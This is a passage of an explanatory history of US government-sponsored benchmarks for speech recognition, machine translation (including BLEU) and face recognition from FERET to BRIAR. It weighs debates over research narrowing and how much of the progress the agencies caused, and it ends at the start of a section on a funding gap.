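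Liberman is not a neutral witness, since he founded the Linguistic Data Consortium, which distributes the data, and wrote a history of the DARPA programs with Wayne. But the change in researchers' habits is also visible outside DARPA's circle. Church and Hestness recall that evaluation sections were unusual in language-processing papers in the early 1990s but standard a decade later. Academic conferences began running contests without DARPA or NIST, and companies such as Netflix later paid for their own. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes benchmarks as having grown from a tool for funding decisions into the dominant way of evaluating machine learning. DARPA did change a norm, if the test is whether people it never funded adopted the practice.

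Church and Hestness point out that researchers on document search had been promoting shared tasks since the 1960s, so DARPA did not invent the shared test. It added a regular schedule, a government referee and enough money to get researchers to tolerate both.

### Word error rates from 1987 to 2026

In October 1987 the best systems recognized about 96% of the words correctly. Their word error rate, which also counts wrongly added words, was about 6.5%. These systems relied on a grammar that listed which words could follow which, reducing the effective number of choices for each word from about 1,000 to about 60. Without the grammar, the worst results had about 20% of the words right and so many wrong additions that the word error rate was about 155%.

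When scores on one kind of speech improved, DARPA moved to a harder kind. In 1991, Wayne was already planning to replace the read-aloud commands. Researchers went on to news broadcasts and to Switchboard, a collection of telephone conversations in which people interrupt each other, mumble and change their minds. Early Switchboard systems got about half the words wrong. Two of the experiments described by ISIP, a university speech-research group, each lowered the error rate by 1.1 percentage points. Progress on broadcasts was faster. *1998 Broadcast News Benchmark Test Results* (Pallett, Fiscus and colleagues, 1998) reports a best error rate of 13.5%, down from 16.2% a year earlier.

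In 2002 DARPA started a program called EARS (Effective, Affordable, Reusable Speech-to-Text). Its manager, Wayne, described it that year in a speech published in *Human Language Technology*. Military and intelligence linguists were spending their days listening to recordings, and Wayne wanted to let them read transcripts instead, which is much quicker. He put error rates on unclassified test data at 15–30% for broadcasts and 25–50% for conversations. The program aimed to reduce them to 5–10% in English, Chinese and Arabic within five years. The systems were also supposed to mark who was speaking and where sentences ended.

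Speech Technology's *What's New in Government-Sponsored Speech Recognition Research* called the goal of cutting errors in recognizing conversations fivefold in five years "extremely ambitious". Errors would have had to fall by about 28% every year. On broadcasts, they fell by about 17% between 1997 and 1998, and five years at that pace would have brought a 25% error rate down only to 10%.

DARPA came close to its EARS goal on English broadcasts but missed it on conversations. NIST's *Rich Transcription Evaluation* lists a fall 2004 test that covered both kinds of speech in all three languages. The best English systems then had error rates of roughly 10% on broadcasts and 15% on telephone calls, and the rates for Arabic and Chinese calls were much higher. From 2005 the series covered only meetings in English, so it stopped measuring progress toward the EARS goal about halfway through the planned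 five years. A Microsoft system got below 6% on a Switchboard test of telephone conversations in 2016, long after EARS had ended, using neural networks that the EARS teams did not have.

LibriSpeech, the most widely used test of recent years, consists of recordings of people reading audiobooks. In April 2026, Codesota's *Speech Recognition Benchmarks*, a website that tracks scores, listed error rates of 1.5–2% for the best systems on LibriSpeech's clean recordings, close to the error rate of the reference transcripts. Researchers have moved on to noisy meetings, strong accents and speakers who switch between languages.

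| Speech | Date | Word error rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read commands, about 1,000 words, with grammar | 1987 | about 6.5% (best) | Pallett |
| Read commands, without grammar | 1987 | about 155% (worst) | Pallett |
| Telephone conversations, early Switchboard research | 1990s | 45–55% | ISIP |
| English news broadcasts | 1998 | 13.5% (best) | Pallett and colleagues |
| Broadcasts, various sources | 2002 | 15–30% | Wayne |
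| Conversations | 2002 | 25–50% | Wayne |
| Audiobooks, clean recordings | 2026 | 1.5–2% (best) | Codesota |

The error rates of 6.5% in 1987 and 25–50% in 2002 are not directly comparable and do not mean that systems got worse, since the earlier systems could not have attempted a telephone conversation at all. Test scores also understate the error rates in actual use, which lecture slides from ISIP in about 2000 put at two to four times those in evaluations.

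### TIDES and the automatic scoring of translation

Wayne also managed TIDES (Translingual Information Detection, Extraction and Summarization), which aimed to let English speakers find and understand material in other languages, mainly Chinese and Arabic. Both programs belonged to the DARPA office that ran Total Information Awareness. TIDES teams worked on finding relevant documents, extracting facts about people and events, summarizing, and translating. Wayne called translation the hardest of these tasks and probably the most important.

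Translation was hard to test because a sentence has many good translations, whereas a spoken sentence has one correct transcript. Having people grade the output takes days, which is too slow for frequent tests. In the 2002 speech, Wayne reported that his teams had just held their first translation test with "a novel automated evaluation paradigm". He did not name the measure, but it was almost certainly either BLEU, which Kishore Papineni and colleagues at IBM published that year with DARPA support, or NIST's variation on it.

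BLEU compares a machine's translation with one or more human translations of the same text, on the assumption that a good translation will share many words and phrases with them. The usual formula is:

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Here p₁ is the share of the machine's words that also appear in the human version, p₂ the share of its two-word sequences, and so on up to four words. A word counts as a match only as many times as it appears in the human version, so a machine cannot score well by repeating "the". BP, the brevity penalty, is 1 if the machine's version is longer than the human one and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise, where r is the length of the human version and c the length of the machine's. Without it, a machine could score well by printing only the few words most likely to match.

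Suppose the human translation is "the minister arrived in the capital on Monday morning" and the machine writes "the minister arrived in the city on Monday". Seven of the machine's eight words appear in the human version, as do five of its seven two-word sequences, three of its six three-word sequences and two of its five four-word sequences. Multiplying 7/8, 5/7, 3/6 and 2/5 gives 0.125, and the fourth root of that is about 0.59. Because the machine used eight words and the human used nine, the brevity penalty is e^(−1/8), or about 0.88. Multiplying the fourth root by the penalty gives a score of 0.52.

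Suppose another machine writes "the minister never arrived in the capital on Monday morning". The four shares are 9/10, 7/9, 5/8 and 4/7, which multiply to 0.25, and there is no brevity penalty. The score is 0.71. The translation that reverses the meaning therefore scores much higher than the one that says "city" for "capital". Researchers normally calculate BLEU over hundreds of sentences, where accidents like this partly cancel out, but it still gives every word the same weight, as word error rate does.

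BLEU was often good enough for a researcher choosing between two versions of the same system, and it gave translation researchers the quick feedback that speech researchers already had. Sponsors with more at stake wanted a better measure. The yearly translation tests for GALE, a later DARPA program that ran from 2006 to 2011, measured how many edits the output needed to become fluent and accurate, according to NIST's *Past Projects*. By about 2020, the main academic translation contests used many human judges, who did not know which system had produced each translation, as Yvette Graham describes in an essay for the OECD.

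### Prange's worry

Within five years of the first test, both academics and government officials had begun complaining that the tests were narrowing research. At a DARPA workshop in 1992, the program committee asked officials in the audience for their views. Wayne chaired the discussion and published the criticisms of his own program in *Session 14*.

John Prange of the NSA was pleased with the attention language research was getting. But he worried that so many speech groups were using variations on hidden Markov models, and that evaluation might be pushing effort toward whatever was easy to evaluate. Tim Anderson, from an Air Force laboratory, thought it unwise for most of the field "to ride one wagon" and suspected that the annual tests kept researchers from trying other approaches. Susan Chipman of the Office of Naval Research disliked the use of brute statistics without a good theory.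 A visitor said that frequent tests encouraged researchers to "hug the shore".

The defenders did not deny that the field needed new ideas. A senior researcher answered that playing down evaluation would wreck progress, and that the way to get innovation was to set harder problems. Someone from the government added that anyone with an unconventional method still needed some way to show that it helped.

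That reply holds for a method that already works. Hidden Markov models had been unfashionable, and a test helped them beat an approach with more prestigious supporters. The reply is weaker for a method that needs ten years of work, or much faster computers, before it can compete. Hidden Markov models remained at the center of speech recognition for about two decades after Prange spoke, so he was right about the concentration, but this does not show whether a better alternative was available.

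### The monoculture argument

Koch and Peterson make a much larger version of Prange's argument. They claim that benchmarking prepared the way for an "epistemic monoculture", in which nearly everyone in AI pursues a single approach, building ever larger neural networks. (Deep learning is the usual name for work with networks of many layers.)

Koch and Peterson argue that most sciences judge a result slowly and by several standards, such as accuracy, simplicity and explainability. A benchmark gives an immediate score based only on accuracy. This did little harm in the 1990s and 2000s, because several families of methods were about equally accurate on the computers of the time and journals still cared about other qualities, such as how few examples a method needed. Then in 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won the ImageNet contest for recognizing objects in photographs by more than ten percentage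 points. After that, bigger networks with more data kept scoring higher, so the safest way to publish was to improve the current winner slightly. Large technology companies, which could afford the biggest networks, also preferred a predictable gain to a gamble. A scientist at Apple told Koch and Peterson that the improvement from more data and computation might shrink, "but at least you are guaranteed".

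They interviewed 45 people, including officials who had introduced the tests at DARPA and NIST. They also searched about 90,000 papers, published between 1993 and 2018 at 14 leading AI conferences, for keywords associated with five approaches, and estimated how fast papers on each were appearing. Papers on deep learning began to increase rapidly in 2013. The number of papers on the other approaches stayed roughly level, so their share fell as the field grew rapidly.

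The counts show that the field concentrated on deep learning, but they are weak evidence that benchmarks were the cause. Researchers would also have moved to deep learning if it had simply worked much better. To separate the two explanations, we would need a comparable field with the same computers and no benchmarks, and there isn't one. Benchmarks and a variety of methods also coexisted for 25 years, which is hard to reconcile with a simple version of the thesis. Koch and Peterson accept much of this and give full weight to graphics chips, large datasets and corporate money. A revised version of the paper, *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, describes a symbiosis in which the networks were so opaque that it was difficult to judge them by anything except a benchmark.

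Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make the more modest and defensible claim that benchmarks delay new approaches by making them compete with old ones that have had years of tuning. Their best example is neural translation. Researchers had tried it by 1997, but statistical systems dominated the tests until the mid-2010s, when neural ones could beat them almost immediately. Lotfi and colleagues concede that the better method did eventually win on the benchmarks, and that it also had to wait for faster computers and more data. It is therefore uncertain how much harm the delay did. If hardware was the main obstacle, a test more lenient toward new methods would have kept a few more people working on neural translation but would not have made it succeed much sooner.

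Kenneth Church's testimony is harder to dismiss, because he helped bring statistical methods back into language research. In a passage that he and Hestness reprint, he recalls that his group had only wanted a seat at the table, but "now there is no longer much room for anything else".

### Why benchmarks worked anyway

Some researchers don't think the losses matter much. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, compared people who prefer methods with a good theory to someone who looks for lost keys under a street light because the light is better there. Koch and Peterson themselves say it is impossible to know whether a monoculture is better or worse than ordinary science at producing knowledge, but they call this one extraordinarily productive.

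Computer scientist Moritz Hardt takes a different view in the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*. He agrees with all the usual complaints about benchmarks, including that they narrow research, but calls them "the mistake that made machine learning." He is puzzled that they worked at all. Statistical theory required researchers to lock the test data away, but from the 1990s on they increasingly put test sets on the internet and checked their systems against them thousands of times.

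His explanation is that a benchmark's ranking of systems is much more reliable than their scores. An image classifier's accuracy varies a good deal between datasets, even similar ones, but the systems that do best on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten categories, mostly also do best on ImageNet. Researchers also built ImageNot, a dataset of messy web images that matches ImageNet in size but is otherwise as different as they could make it. When they trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, the ranking was the same. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* examined over 100 contests on the website Kaggle, where entrants could repeatedly check their scores on one set of data before a final ranking on another, and found little sign that they had merely fitted their systems to the first set.

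The stable ranking of designs on ImageNot is a good answer to the suspicion that the progress was an illusion, but it does not address Prange's objection. Those designs were all neural networks, so their ranking shows which one to use but gives no information about approaches that people had stopped developing.

Hardt also doubts that this reliability will last. Language models train on huge quantities of internet text, so one model may outrank another because its training data included more material resembling the test. He suggests training every model on the same practice material before comparing them. Many benchmarks now combine dozens of tasks into one ranking, and adding a weak model to the list can change the order of the strongest ones. As models surpass the people who grade them, it also becomes difficult to determine the right answers.

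Tests also often no longer have an independent evaluator. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (2026) examined 139 model releases from 11 major developers in 2025 and found that their announcements highlighted 231 different benchmarks. The developers chose which scores to feature, which DARPA's contractors could not do.

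## Face recognition benchmarks from FERET to Janus and BRIAR

Police and intelligence agencies often have a photograph of a face and want to identify the person. Researchers can't do much to meet that need until somebody has decided whose faces to collect, how to photograph them, which comparisons a system must make and how to score the answers. Those decisions produce a benchmark, which consists of a dataset, a task and a scoring rule. Researchers often keep using a benchmark to compare systems long after the program that paid for it has ended.

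American agencies have sponsored face recognition benchmarks since 1993. The agencies' needs have changed fairly little, but the test images have become much harder because the early benchmarks left out many of the faces the agencies most wanted to recognize.

### FERET

In the early 1990s, papers on face recognition commonly reported success rates above 95%, but on photographs of fewer than 50 people. Few groups used the same photographs, so nobody could tell whose method was better. In 1993 the Defense Department's counterdrug technology program set up FERET (Face Recognition Technology) to provide a large collection of photographs and a common test. Raji and Fried put the cost at $6.5 million.

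*The FERET Evaluation Methodology for Face-Recognition Algorithms* (Phillips, Moon and colleagues, 1998) describes how the program collected its images. Photographers held 15 sessions between August 1993 and July 1996, using the same equipment setup each time. At each sitting they took five to 11 pictures of a person, including two from the front with different expressions and others from the side. Some people returned for another sitting, in a few cases more than two years later. The collection grew to 14,126 images of 1,199 people. Researchers received the images from about a third of the sittings, and the government withheld the rest.

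The organizers controlled the difficulty of the test mainly through their choice of photographs. Phillips and colleagues call setting the right difficulty the "three bears problem". If a test is too easy, teams spend their time tuning methods that already work. If it is too hard, every system fails and the scores don't show which is best.

For the third test, which began in September 1996, each team received 3,323 images of "known" faces and 3,816 of "unknown" ones, all with random file names. Teams had to finish training their systems beforehand. They then had three days, with an organizer supervising, to calculate a similarity score for every pair of known and unknown images, about 12.7 million in all. The organizers kept every score, so they could later assemble new galleries of, for example, 200 or 1,000 people and work out how each system would have done without running it again.

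The easiest task was to match two frontal photographs from the same sitting. In August 1994 the best fully automatic system, searching a gallery of 317 people, ranked the right person first for 78% of the faces. The best score was 93% with 831 people in March 1995, and 95% with 1,196 people in March 1997. Photographs from different dates were much harder to match. The University of Southern California's system, one of the strongest, matched 57–58% of them in 1995 and did no better in 1997. Photographs taken at least a year apart were the hardest. A counterdrug officer would rarely have two photographs of a suspect from the same sitting, so the 95% score was the least relevant to the sponsor's needs.

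Scores also depended on who was in the gallery. When the organizers divided the people into galleries of about 200, the average score ranged from 80% to 94% for photographs from the same sitting and from 24% to 69% for later ones. On the later photographs, one University of Maryland system came third on one gallery and ninth on several others. Moritz Hardt's finding that a benchmark's rankings are more reliable than its scores doesn't seem to extend to tests this small.

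### Vendor tests, gait and the Grand Challenge

By 2000 companies were selling face recognition, and NIST began the Face Recognition Vendor Test to measure their products. The first test used 13,872 images of about 1,462 people. For the 2002 test, the State Department supplied 121,589 photographs of 37,437 Mexican visa applicants. The best system put the right person first in 85% of searches when the gallery held 800 people, but in only 73% when it held all 37,437. Accuracy fell by two to three percentage points each time the gallery doubled. By 2013, Raji and Fried report, the test data had grown to 30.2 million photographs of 14.4 million people.

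Visa applicants look at the camera in decent light, so a test built from their photographs is a good guide for a consulate checking for duplicate applications, but a poor one for recognizing people as they walk past a camera.

DARPA's Human ID at a Distance program, which began in 2000, funded research on the harder problem of identifying people from far away by their faces and their gait, or way of walking. Jonathon Phillips, who had directed the FERET tests, managed the program. Its gait benchmark had 1,870 video sequences of 122 people. Researchers varied the camera angle, shoes, walking surface and date, and had some people carry a briefcase. Their baseline, a simple program that compared silhouettes, identified 78% of people in the easiest of the 12 experiments and 3% in the hardest. Changes of surface and date reduced accuracy the most, which suggested that it would be hard to recognize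 a suspect in another place months later.

Phillips next ran NIST's Face Recognition Grand Challenge from 2004 to 2006. In the 2002 vendor test, the best systems had rejected about 20% of same-person pairs at a false match rate of 0.1%. The Grand Challenge's goal was to cut this to 2%. Researchers received about 50,000 recordings, including high-resolution photographs and three-dimensional scans. One of the six experiments compared studio portraits with pictures taken in hallways and outdoors.

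NIST measured the outcome in its 2006 vendor test, using photographs the developers had not seen. At the same false match rate, the best systems rejected only about 1% of same-person pairs when the photographs were frontal, sharp and well lit, but more than 10% in uneven light. NIST put the comparable rejection rate for good portraits at 79% in 1993 and 54% in 1997, so the rate fell nearly eightyfold in 13 years. Some of that improvement came from better cameras, since the 2006 photographs had far more detail than FERET's.

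### Labeled Faces in the Wild and DeepFace

In 2007 researchers at the University of Massachusetts released Labeled Faces in the Wild, which became the test that academics and technology companies cared about most in the following years. It contains 13,233 photographs of 5,749 people, downloaded from the web. Nobody had posed for the dataset, so the lighting, expressions and backgrounds varied far more than in FERET. A system must classify each of 6,000 pairs of photographs as showing the same person or two different people. Half the pairs show the same person, and the system's score is the share of pairs it classifies correctly.

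In 2014 Facebook's DeepFace scored 97.35%, cutting the previous best system's error by 27%. It combined seven neural networks, which Facebook had trained on 4.4 million photographs of 4,030 people from its own site, a collection that no outside researcher could use. DeepFace came close to human accuracy, which other networks passed within about a year. A table in *Unconstrained Still/Video-Based Face Verification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Chen, Ranjan and colleagues, 2016) gives human accuracy on the same benchmark as 99.20%, although Raji and Fried at one point call DeepFace the first system to beat humans at this task.

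One of those was Google's FaceNet, which scored 99.63% after training on 260 million photographs of eight million people. Like Bledsoe's program, FaceNet turns each face into a list of numbers and compares the lists, but nobody tells it to measure the distance between the eyes. It learns what to measure from sets of three photographs, two of one person and one of somebody else. For each set, the training program calculates a penalty:

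Penalty = max(0, d_same − d_different + m)

Here d_same is the squared distance between the lists for the two photographs of one person, d_different is the squared distance between one of those lists and the stranger's, and m is the margin by which d_different should exceed d_same. Suppose d_same is 0.8, d_different is 0.9 and the margin is 0.2. The stranger's list is farther away by only 0.1, which is 0.1 less than the margin, so the penalty is 0.1. The program adjusts the network slightly to reduce the penalty and goes on to the next set. After many millions of adjustments, photographs of the same person tend to produce similar lists, even for people who were not in the training data.

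By 2016 the leading score on Labeled Faces in the Wild was 99.79%, according to *Towards the Design of an End-to-End Automated System* (Chellappa, Chen and colleagues, 2016). That is about 13 mistakes on 6,000 pairs, against 22 for FaceNet, and such a small difference could easily be luck. The test was also too small to measure the error rates that matter in a large search. It has only 3,000 different-person pairs, so a system with a false match rate of one in 10,000 would probably make no false matches. Chellappa and colleagues also report that a network trained on 500 million faces scored only in the low seventies on MegaFace, a test in which the system must find the right face among up to a million others.

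### The faces that IJB-A put back

IARPA launched its Janus program in 2014, the same year DeepFace appeared. According to IARPA's *Janus* page, intelligence analysts had more photographs and videos than they could look through, and the available software worked best on passport-style portraits. IARPA wanted systems that could combine all the available pictures of a person, at different ages, angles and lighting, so that extra footage would help analysts instead of adding to their work. It hired four lead contractors: SRI International, Systems & Technology Research, the University of Maryland and the University of Southern California.

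Janus also needed a new benchmark. In *Pushing the Frontiers of Unconstrained Face Detection and Recognition*, Klare, Klein and colleagues (2015) found a flaw in how Labeled Faces in the Wild and similar datasets had been assembled. Their creators had picked out faces in web photographs with a standard, free detector designed for people looking more or less at the camera. The detector usually missed faces that were turned away, in deep shadow or partly covered by a hand, so most of them never entered the collections. Researchers therefore knew that their systems were very accurate on faces an ordinary detector could find, but almost nothing about how they performed on other faces.

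For the first Janus benchmark, IJB-A, Klare and colleagues paid online workers to draw a box around every face instead of using a detector. At least five workers checked each image. The researchers then tested the old detector on the same images. It found 37% of the faces when set to make one false detection per ten images, and 17% when set to make one per 100. Most of the faces in IJB-A would therefore have been left out if the researchers had used that detector to find them, as was usual.

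IJB-A covers 500 public figures from every inhabited continent, with 5,712 images and 2,085 videos. It has far fewer people than Labeled Faces in the Wild, but several pictures and at least one video of each, which the program's main idea required.

### Templates

Commercial systems of the time treated each photograph separately, so if the police had eight pictures of a suspect, the system stored eight descriptions of his face and compared a new picture with each. In the Janus benchmarks the basic unit is a template, a single description of a person built from whatever images and video are available. Analysts often have several pictures of the people they are looking for. The FBI's most-wanted list, for instance, usually shows more than one picture of each person.

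The simplest way to build a template is to turn every image into a list of numbers and average the lists. Chen and colleagues, part of Maryland's Janus team, found that this gives too much weight to video. If a template contains one clear photograph and 20 nearly identical video frames, the photograph counts for only 1/21 of the average. If the program averages the frames first and then averages the result with the photograph, the photograph counts for half. With this change, the Maryland system accepted 88.9% of same-person pairs on IJB-A, up from 84.6%, at a false match rate of 1%.

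In IJB-A's verification test, a system decides whether two templates show the same person. To make this harder, the different-person pairs always have the same gender and similar skin color, so a system can't reject a pair on gender alone. The identification test leaves 55 of the 167 test subjects out of the gallery, so a system searches the remaining 112 for someone who may not be there. IJB-A repeats the whole procedure on ten random divisions of its 500 people and averages the results.

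The first scores on IJB-A were low. A government-owned system designed for difficult photographs accepted 40.6% of same-person pairs at a false match rate of 1%, and 19.8% at 0.1%. On Labeled Faces in the Wild, the best systems accepted about 99% at a false match rate of 1%. The government system could not process the many IJB-A pictures in which only one eye was visible, so it received the lowest possible score for those.

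### From IJB-A to IJB-C

IJB-A was too small to measure low false match rates reliably. Each of its ten divisions has 10,000 pairs of different people, so a false match rate of 0.1% amounts to ten false matches and a rate of 0.01% to just one. At the lower rate, a single pair of lookalikes could decide the result. *IARPA Janus Benchmark-B Face Dataset*, by Whitelam, Taborsky and colleagues, raised the totals to 1,845 people and eight million different-person pairs. A rate of 0.01% now amounts to 800 false matches, enough for a stable measurement.

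Whitelam and colleagues also designed tests to resemble particular jobs. One simulates checking people at an entrance, another a forensic search with a mixture of photographs and video, and a third a search for someone in surveillance footage. In the clustering test, the system has to sort unlabeled faces by person. IJB-B also includes 10,044 pictures with no face in them, because most surveillance footage has none and an analyst loses time when the software detects a face that isn't there.

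The final version, IJB-C, has 3,531 people, 11,779 videos and 15.6 million different-person pairs. *IARPA Janus Benchmark*, the paper that introduced it, explains that the new subjects added more partly hidden faces and a wider range of occupations. In the older tests, someone had already marked the face to recognize. IJB-C added tests in which contractors received unmarked photographs or whole videos, and their systems had to find every face and search the galleries for it. According to the official guide, NIST's *IARPA Janus Benchmark C* (2017), one of these tests resembles "the operational workflow performed in practice today".

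In a decade, researchers went from comparing pairs of snapshots to finding persons of interest in large amounts of raw video, a task close to the one IARPA's analysts had described at the start.

### How far accuracy rose

The table shows the share of same-person pairs accepted at three false match rates. The IJB-C figures come from *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition* (Kim, Jain and Liu, 2025). A dash means the source gives no figure.

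| Benchmark | System | At 1% | At 0.1% | At 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IJB-A | Government-owned system, 2015 | 40.6% | 19.8% | – |
| IJB-A | Best verification entry in NIST's 2015 challenge | about 82% | 65% | – |
| IJB-A | Best results listed by Chen and colleagues | 93.9% | 81.3% | – |
| IJB-C | UniTSFace, trained on 0.5 million images | – | – | 89.8% |
| IJB-C | UniTSFace, trained on 42 million images | – | – | 98.0% |

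At a false match rate of 0.1%, the share of same-person pairs that the best systems missed fell from 80% to 19% in about two years. The best result on IJB-C is a 2% miss rate at a false match rate of 0.01%.

That is a large improvement, but the first and last rows are not strictly comparable. IJB-A's rule about gender and skin color made its different-person pairs unusually hard, and the descriptions of IJB-B and IJB-C mention no such rule for their main verification tests. A low false match rate is easier to reach when many of the pairs look nothing alike. The steep trend within IJB-A is safer evidence of improvement.

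The last two rows show how much accuracy depended on training data. UniTSFace, a training method from 2023, produced a network that missed about 10% of same-person pairs when trained on half a million photographs of 10,000 people, and one that missed 2% when trained on 42 million photographs of two million people. Kim and colleagues plotted the best published results for seven training collections and found that the gains were flattening out at about the larger size.

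Larger training collections also risk including part of the test. IJB-C's designers could avoid overlap only with collections that already existed. The subjects are celebrities, so a later collection of two million people from the web could easily include some of them unless its makers removed them.

Wrong labels are another limit. NIST's guide to IJB-C lists pages of corrections, some of which came from two of the contractors taking the test. The benchmark had listed Queen Máxima of the Netherlands as two different people, and ten video frames labeled "Tony Blair" showed someone else. IJB-C has 19,557 same-person pairs, so a 2% miss rate means about 390 misses. If similar errors remain, they could account for a noticeable share of those misses, and a system would have to match the wrong labels to get a perfect score.

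### BRIAR

All the pictures in the Janus benchmarks came from the web, so somebody had thought each of them worth publishing. IARPA's next program, BRIAR (Biometric Recognition and Identification at Altitude and Range), deals with footage that few people would publish. It began in about 2021 and aims to recognize people from hundreds of meters away or from a drone. At that range, a face may be only a few pixels wide, and warm air makes the picture shimmer. From above, a hat or a forehead can hide most of the features. BRIAR's teams therefore combine the face with gait and body shape, much as Human ID at a Distance had tried to do 20 years earlier.

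The web had no suitable collection of such footage labeled with names, so Oak Ridge National Laboratory filmed volunteers. The first published version of the dataset had about 1,000 people, more than 350,000 still images and 1,300 hours of video. The cameras were on the ground at distances of up to 1,000 meters, and on drones and in other raised positions. The volunteers changed clothes between recordings so that a system could not match them by clothing alone.

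FarSight, the system developed by Michigan State University's BRIAR team, finds and tracks the people in a video, repairs some of the blur, and describes each person's face, walk and body separately. It compares people on each of the three and combines the results, giving less weight to the face when its image is poor. In 2025 the team reported that, at a false match rate of 0.1%, the share of same-person pairs the system accepted was 34.1 percentage points higher in the latest version than in the first. This implies that the first version rejected at least 34% of those pairs.

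NIST used BRIAR footage in its own 2025 test of face recognition in video, so other developers can now work on the problem too. That problem is still far from solved, and Kim and colleagues, who work at the same university as the FarSight team, list low-quality images and combining face with gait among the field's open challenges.

### NIST's current figures

On good photographs, the best systems now make very few mistakes. The National Institute of Justice reports that the leading algorithms failed in 0.2% of searches in NIST's 2018 test, compared with 4% in 2014, and that algorithms from 25 developers outperformed the best one from 2014. NIST staff attributed the improvement to neural networks, which had almost completely replaced the older methods.

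By 2025 the best figure was lower still. Kim and colleagues cite a NIST test in which the software searched for travelers at the border among photographs of 12.4 million people and missed 0.13% of the travelers, or about one search in 770. FERET's best system failed in one search out of 20 with a gallery of 1,196 people, even though both photographs came from the same sitting. The survey's summary does not give the accompanying false match rate, however, and a system can always miss fewer people by raising more false alarms.

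### Why field results are worse

Over the same years, some public trials went very badly. Raji and Fried contrast the near-perfect test scores with eight trials in London between 2016 and 2018, in which 96% of the people flagged as suspects were misidentified. New York's transit authority tried the technology on drivers and gave up after it failed to identify anybody.

The London figure doesn't necessarily contradict NIST's results. Suppose 50,000 people walk past a camera, and the police have a watchlist of 1,000. The system makes 50 million comparisons. Even with a false match rate of one in a million, it will raise about 50 false alarms. If ten people on the list walk past and the system spots nine of them, 50 of its 59 alerts (85%) are wrong. The algorithm would do very well by NIST's measures, but most of the people officers stopped would be innocent. A higher threshold or a shorter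 watchlist would cut the false alarms, but the police would find fewer of the people they want.

New York's failure had a different cause. A driver moving at speed behind a windshield is much harder to photograph well than a visa applicant, and changing the threshold cannot recover a face that the camera never captured properly. NIST's ordinary tests use existing photographs and leave out the camera, the weather, the age of the watchlist photograph and the officer who has to decide what to do about an alert.

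An Army Research Laboratory experiment shows how strongly a score depends on the match between the test pictures and the intended use. The laboratory retrained Maryland's Janus software on Defense Department photographs, which resemble driver's license pictures and mostly show men from a limited region. *Accelerating Image Recognition Using High Performance Computing* (2023) reports that the retrained versions generally did worse than the original on IJB-C but better on Defense Department photographs of people not in the training set, where they accepted 99% of same-person pairs and the original accepted 90%.

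Both results are at a false match rate of one in ten million. The test had just under 20 million different-person pairs, so that rate is based on about two false matches, and the exact percentages are not very reliable. The retrained software also did better on a simpler measure. When the laboratory searched for a person among the department's photographs, the original software ranked the right one first about 96% of the time, and the best retrained version more than 99%. An agency that relied only on IJB-C to choose between the two would have bought the one that worked less well on its own photographs.

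## How much of the progress the agencies caused

Speech and face recognition improved greatly while the agencies were paying for research and tests, but they would probably have improved somewhat anyway. The counterfactual effect of a program is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Suppose the best error rate falls from 40% to 20% during a program. If it would have fallen to 25% without the program, the effect is five percentage points, not 20. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the program, so historians have to look for substitutes, such as years when the money stopped or groups that the agency never paid.

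### Being first, being cited and paying

An agency's effect on progress is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the agency. Being first, producing data that researchers cite or funding the work does not establish that difference, although people often credit agencies for these reasons.

The earliest known benchmark in machine learning had very little influence. Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, trace it to Bell Laboratories in 1959, where Bill Highleyman and a colleague scanned letters and digits written by 50 people. Highleyman mailed copies on punch cards to other researchers, including Woodrow Bledsoe, who later worked on face recognition. Bledsoe trained his program on 40 of the writers and tested it on the other ten, possibly the first time anyone had divided a dataset in this way. But fewer than 20 copies may have circulated,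 and hardly anyone remembered the data when benchmarks became common in the late 1980s.

Citations can also overstate an agency's contribution. MNIST, a collection of 70,000 handwritten digits, has more than 30,000 citations. Its creators made it from images that NIST had gathered from Census Bureau employees and high school students. But researchers already had a smaller, harder set of digits from the US Postal Service, and many of the papers that cite MNIST would probably have used that set if NIST's images hadn't existed.

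Agency funding makes a difference only if the work would otherwise have been funded later or not at all. Babel, for instance, funded work on the Kaldi toolkit but was not the reason the toolkit existed.

### The argument and its premises

The argument that the agencies caused much of the progress depends on three premises: they funded work that others would not have funded, their tests changed what researchers did, and those changes produced the gains. Each of these can be disputed.

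The premise that nobody else would have funded the work is weakest where a company could expect to sell the result, and stronger for shared resources, which benefit a company's rivals as much as the company itself. Before 1991, the largest commonly used test collection for document search had about 12,000 documents. The first TREC, in 1992, offered about 750,000. *Economic Impact Assessment of NIST's Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) Program* (Rowe, Wood and colleagues, 2010) concluded that no other organization, American or foreign, was working on the problem.

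Researchers may have changed what they worked on because of funding rather than because of the agencies' tests. DARPA's tests and workshops of 1989 to 1994 brought many speech researchers into language processing. Of the 50 most prolific authors whose first papers in the field's main archive date from 1989, 25 worked on speech, and 16 of those 25 never published there again after the tests ended. The archive includes the DARPA workshops' own papers, so some of the 16 may just have gone back to speech conferences. But the other nine stayed, mostly by moving into work on text, and an explanation based on funding would also have to account for the groups that took the tests without any.

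The last premise is the hardest to establish, because computers became much faster over the same years. Rowe and colleagues cite researchers who ran each year's version of their own search system, SMART, on the original 1992 collection and found average gains of 20–25% a year. Because the collection stayed the same, easier documents can't explain the gains, but the comparison doesn't show how fast SMART would have improved without TREC.

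Rowe and colleagues tried to estimate that too, by comparing the actual history with an imagined one in which no public agency had supported TREC. They asked researchers how they had used TREC's resources and what these were worth to them. According to NIST, which commissioned the study, every dollar invested brought researchers benefits of at least $3.35 to $5.07. *Information about Information* (Link, Rowe and Wood, 2011) puts the public investment at about $29 million over two decades, which implies benefits of roughly $100 million to $150 million.

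This is good evidence that TREC saved researchers money, but weaker evidence about progress, because the respondents were guessing what they would have done without a resource that many had used for years. Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, told the team that TREC had less influence on web search from the early 2000s, when search companies' collections outgrew TREC's. There is good evidence that TREC revived research on document search, but little evidence that it produced modern web search.

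### Speech and translation while the money was gone

The gap in agency funding for speech and translation, from about 1975 to 1986, comes closest to a natural experiment. It is an imperfect one because the agencies stopped paying when the prospects looked poor and resumed when computers were getting cheaper. Still, if their money was essential, the field should have stalled during the gap.

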